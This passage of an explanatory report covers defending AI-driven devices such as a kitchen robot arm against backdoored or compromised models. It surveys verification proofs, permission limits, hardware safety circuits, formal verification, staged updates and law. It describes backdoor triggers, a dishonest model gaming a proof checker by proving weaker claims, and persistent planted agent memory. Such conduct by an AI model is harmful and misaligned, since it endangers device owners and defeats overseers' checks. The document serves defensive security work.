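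Zero-knowledge proofs can cover each training step exactly, but training takes many steps and each proof is slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, which was tested on an image model with ten million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Fine-tuning is easier to prove if only a small added part of the model changes. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one such step in two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Recent policy analyses describe such proofs as promising but impractical for the largest models, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who dispute this judgement.

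zkLLMPoT avoids the problem by proving a result of training instead of the training itself. The trainer commits to the finished model, and only then does an auditor choose some test texts. The trainer proves the model's score on them and can't adjust the model to suit the test. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training took. These times are totals of separately measured operations on artificial data, so a complete system might be slower.

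A good score is useful evidence of ability but, like any test that doesn't include the trigger, says little about backdoors.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in whom the checker has to trust.

| Method | What the checker relies on | What a pass shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | The provider not recognising the queries | The tested answers match the original's | Tens of queries, or thousands and more if the provider filters them |
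| Statistical comparison | A trusted copy, and test questions that don't stand out | Frequent substitution is unlikely | Hundreds to tens of thousands of answers |
| Recomputing a sample | Whoever repeats the work, with the parameters, full text and seed | The sampled answers are right, within rounding | Less than the original run for each answer checked |
| Attestation | The hardware's maker and its secret keys | What the server loaded | Little extra computing |
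| Full proof of inference | Cryptography and a correct verifying program | The committed model produced the proved tokens | About 40 to 90 times the original computing |
| Partial proof of inference | The same, plus a limit on tolerated errors | Most of the calculation is right | From milliseconds to several minutes |
| Proof-of-learning | Nobody having forged the training history | The saved copies fit the recorded data | Storage, plus repeating some training steps |
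| Proof of each training step | Cryptography and a correct verifying program | The declared data and procedure produced the parameters | About 1,000 times the original step for light fine-tuning |
| Proof of a training result | The same, plus a good choice of tests | The committed model's score on those tests | About one to two minutes for a 512-token test |

A phone maker that rents servers for its own model would probably do best to use attestation for every request and recompute a random sample of answers. Attestation can cover the rare request that sampling would miss, and recomputation could reveal a provider that forged its attestations. The phone's owner can't recompute answers, and would need a full proof to check one without trusting the maker or its hardware supplier.

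## Limiting what a compromised model can do

No check can rule out every backdoor, so it makes sense to follow Rescorla's advice and treat an agent's model as if it were as malicious as possible. The harm a malicious model can do depends mainly on what the surrounding software and hardware allow. The manufacturer controls those limits, but every ability it withholds from the model makes the product less useful.

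A robot arm fixed to a kitchen worktop could cook, clear up and order groceries while running a model with a backdoor that nobody has found.

### Permissions and payment keys

The model only outputs requests, such as a new position for the hand or an order for milk, which ordinary software carries out or refuses. The arm's operating system could let the model's program use the motors and the grocery service while blocking its access to the front-door lock and the owner's email.

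A permission does little to limit a compromised model unless it is narrow. Rescorla warns that a single tool given to an agent may be able to run any command on the computer, which makes it very hard to work out what harm the tool could do. Permission to operate a whole banking app is similarly broad.

The key that authorises payments should be in a separate component whose memory the model's program can't read. The program sends this component a payee and an amount, and the component signs the payment only if both fit rules the owner has set, such as one named grocer and at most $100 a week. Keeping the key separate also stops an attacker from copying it and continuing to use it after the owner has repaired the arm.

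The model must not be able to change the rules either. If the owner can raise the $100 limit in a phone app, an assistant that operates that app can probably raise it too. Asking the owner to confirm has a similar weakness if the model writes the question.

### Limits on speed and force

A simple circuit can limit the arm's speed without relying on the arm's software. The circuit has its own speed sensor on each joint. If a joint exceeds a fixed maximum speed, the circuit cuts power to the motors and spring-loaded brakes close. The circuit takes no instructions from the model and has no network connection.

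The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½mv²

where m is the moving mass and v its speed. If the mass is 4 kilograms, the arm carries 8 joules at 2 metres a second but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres a second, the usual maximum for an industrial robot while someone is programming it by hand. Reducing the speed by a factor of eight reduces the energy by a factor of 64. A similar circuit can limit force by limiting the current to the motors.

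The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is the best-known case of a manufacturer leaving out such protection. Earlier machines had hardware that blocked dangerous settings, but the Therac-25 relied on software, and it gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Investigators later found a similar programming error in the older Therac-20, whose hardware had prevented any injury.

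A separate safety system is much weaker if an intruder can reprogram it. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers were separate from the main control system but connected to a network, and someone had left their key switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

Cutting the power is also not safe for every device. A robot arm can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops in the fast lane is dangerous, and a drone falls if its motors stop. These devices need a simple backup controller that can pull the car over or land the drone.

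### Backups that work without a network

According to Open Philanthropy, Eckersley recommended disconnected spare copies and thought they were good practice even for systems without AI. Manual controls have the further advantage of needing no software.

In December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because they still knew how to run the equipment manually, a skill that may fade where AI does the work every day.

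CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with agencies from six other countries. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, this guidance for industry stresses human decision-making, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of unusual behaviour.

### Harms that the limits let through

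The table applies each limit to the kitchen arm.

| Limit | Harm it stops | Harm it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system permissions | Unlocking the front door for a burglar | Heating an empty pan until it catches fire, since cooking requires the hob |
| Separate payment component | Sending the owner's savings to the attacker | Ordering food that contains peanuts for someone with an allergy |
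| Speed and force circuit | Swinging a pan at someone's head | Slowly tipping boiling water over the edge of the worktop |
| Off switch and ordinary kitchen controls | Continuing after someone notices, or leaving the owner unable to cook | Anything that happens before someone notices |

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow, for example with a timer that turns off the hob. The force limit has a less obvious gap, because the damage also depends on what the hand is holding. A force of 50 newtons on a rubber pad of one square centimetre gives a pressure of 0.5 megapascals. The same force on one square millimetre of a knife's edge gives 50 megapascals, and the circuit can't detect which one the hand is holding. The manufacturer could keep knives out of the arm's reach, but then the arm couldn't chop vegetables.

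Adding peanuts to a meal is harder to stop, because the arm needs the same movements for ordinary cooking. Detecting it would require knowing what is in the jar and who will eat the meal, which probably requires another model. Rescorla describes the same problem in software, where restricting an agent can stop it from leaking files but not from giving a bad paper a good review.

### Proving that the limits hold

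Permissions and payment rules are software, so they can have flaws of their own. Formal verification can rule out some of these flaws for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Engineers often write the claim they want to prove as

{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true afterwards. For a program that limits the arm's requested speed r, the claim might be

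{r ≥ 0} s = min(r, 0.25) {s ≤ 0.25}

A proof of this covers every speed the model could request, including one an attacker chose.

In 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's record, Steinhardt said that computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, such as that a number stays within a range or that a program can't reach information outside its bounds. He said researchers lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated requirements about the real world. This is a serious objection to trying to prove that a robot is safe, but much less of one to trying to prove that it stays within a speed limit or a memory boundary, which are the kind of requirement he said they could verify.

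Researchers have proved such properties for the whole of seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that keeps other programs apart. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a proof that seL4's C code matches a formal specification. Further proofs cover what each program can access and where information can flow. On such a kernel, a compromised model's program could not read the payment key unless the manufacturer had misconfigured the permissions.

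These proofs assume the hardware works as described. Rowhammer breaks that assumption by flipping bits, and an AI accelerator with the confused-deputy flaw could bypass the kernel. Steinhardt raised a related problem, side channels, which leak information in ways the proofs don't model. Eckersley's examples included a chip's timing, power use and radio emissions. He believed truly secure systems would need hardware rebuilt from the ground up.

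### What researchers can prove about a neural network

A verifier for neural networks starts with a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. For example, two units might each pass on the same input x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third might subtract one from the other. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range calculates a range from −0.2 (0.4 − 0.6) to 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4). If it splits the input range at 0.5 and handles each half separately, the output range narrows to between −0.1 and 0.1.

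Splitting each input's range in half produces 2ᵈ pieces for d inputs, which is 32 for five inputs but far too many to check for even a small image. The best tools therefore also track how each unit's output depends on the input, and split cases according to what individual units do.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a phone assistant.

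The cases closest to proving a device safe were nine control tasks in which a property had to hold in every state within set bounds. Each network included the controller and a description of how the machine moves. But the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and each state consisted of two to six numbers. The proofs also apply to the real machine only as far as that description is accurate.

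Proofs about vision cover much less of what a robot will meet. In one set of cases, the property to prove was that a model recognising indoor objects through a robot's camera gives the same answer when the camera moves very slightly, for instance by a hundredth of a millimetre. A working robot's camera moves far more than that between pictures.

Making a classifier easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One network trained for this purpose on small pictures classified 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, a verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Such proofs wouldn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a yellow square, which changes a few pixels by much more.

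Steinhardt's doubt about stating real-world requirements still applies. Nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, so researchers can't formally state, let alone prove, that a car will stop for every pedestrian. Instead, they prove that small changes to a labelled picture don't change the model's answer.

VNN-LIB 2.0, a newer format for writing these properties, can describe several networks at once. A manufacturer might eventually use it to prove that a compressed model always gives nearly the same output as the original, but verifiers would first have to handle much larger models.

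Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network on the device rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold there. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

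### Proofs written by AI

The runner-up in that competition, Vibecheck, was largely the work of AI. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 cases and had no recorded wrong results.

AI has reduced the effort of proving properties of ordinary software even more. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, which is what a device runs, so they don't rely on the compiler translating the source code correctly. They total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

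Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof. Nobody needs to read the proofs, and a manufacturer could even accept one from a model it doesn't trust.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested this on Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that share memory. A single lemma, or step towards a larger result, can take an expert days to prove. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's core, with up to thirty attempts at each. Earlier systems had proved about 12% to 48% of the theorems in other, mostly easier collections. Iris's original proofs are public, so Claude may have seen many of them in training, but it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet transferred to a different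 proof language.

People had already written the statements of these lemmas. A dishonest model could pass a proof checker by proving something weaker than the manufacturer wanted, or by assuming the result. To guard against this, Kan and colleagues rejected output that added assumptions or that altered or omitted lemmas. A manufacturer would still need someone to read the specification carefully.

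With AI-written proofs, it takes much less work to verify the permission system, the payment component and the software that installs updates. It is still difficult to state what a pedestrian detector should do.

### Updating and recovering a fleet

A manufacturer with a million devices can limit the damage from a bad model by sending it to 10,000 of them first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers almost immediately, so even a small first stage would have exposed it.

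Rarer faults take longer to appear. If a fault occurs on average once in 100,000 days of use, 10,000 devices would have to run the model for 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it. A backdoor may not appear at all, because an attacker can wait to trigger it until every device has the update. Staging also delays urgent repairs, so a manufacturer fixing a flaw that attackers are already using may have to accept more risk of a bad update.

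To allow rollback, a device can keep its earlier model in a second storage area and switch back if the new one fails. This conflicts with the protected record of the minimum allowed version, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old, flawed model. One solution is to raise the minimum only after the new model has run well for some time. Another is to check that the old model does not have the flaw, then sign it again under a new version number.

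The earlier model has to date from before the compromise, which is hard to establish when a backdoor may have been there for years. The manufacturer also has to clear the agent's saved memory and settings, or instructions like those AgentWorm saved would still be there when the earlier model started.

Recovery is much harder if the attacker controls the update channel. An attacker with the signing key can send every device a harmful model and raise the minimum version so the devices reject the good one. They could also replace the public key or turn updates off, and the manufacturer could not then send a repair.

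In February 2022, attackers got into the network that the satellite internet provider Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection, but they kept generating electricity because each could run on its own.

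Manufacturers can prepare by keeping a separate recovery key offline and building its public half into the startup program, where an update can't replace it. The owner or a technician could then reinstall a trusted model by cable, without using the compromised update channel. At 15 minutes each, repairing a million devices this way would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year.

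### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The full Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Makers will then have to protect programs and settings from unauthorised changes and provide security updates. Products already on the market by then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but their makers must still report vulnerabilities and incidents, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

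Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, makers must guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to fool the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery, which includes many robots, to a separate law that must contain matching requirements by August 2028. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to cars either.

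Two UN regulations cover cars instead. R155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. R156 requires them to protect software updates from tampering and to ensure that the vehicle returns to its previous software or a safe state if an update fails. In the EU, both have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

None of these laws explicitly requires a maker to search a model's parameters for hidden behaviour. Their rules against tampering could cover the model file, but a maker could probably meet them with hashes and signatures alone.
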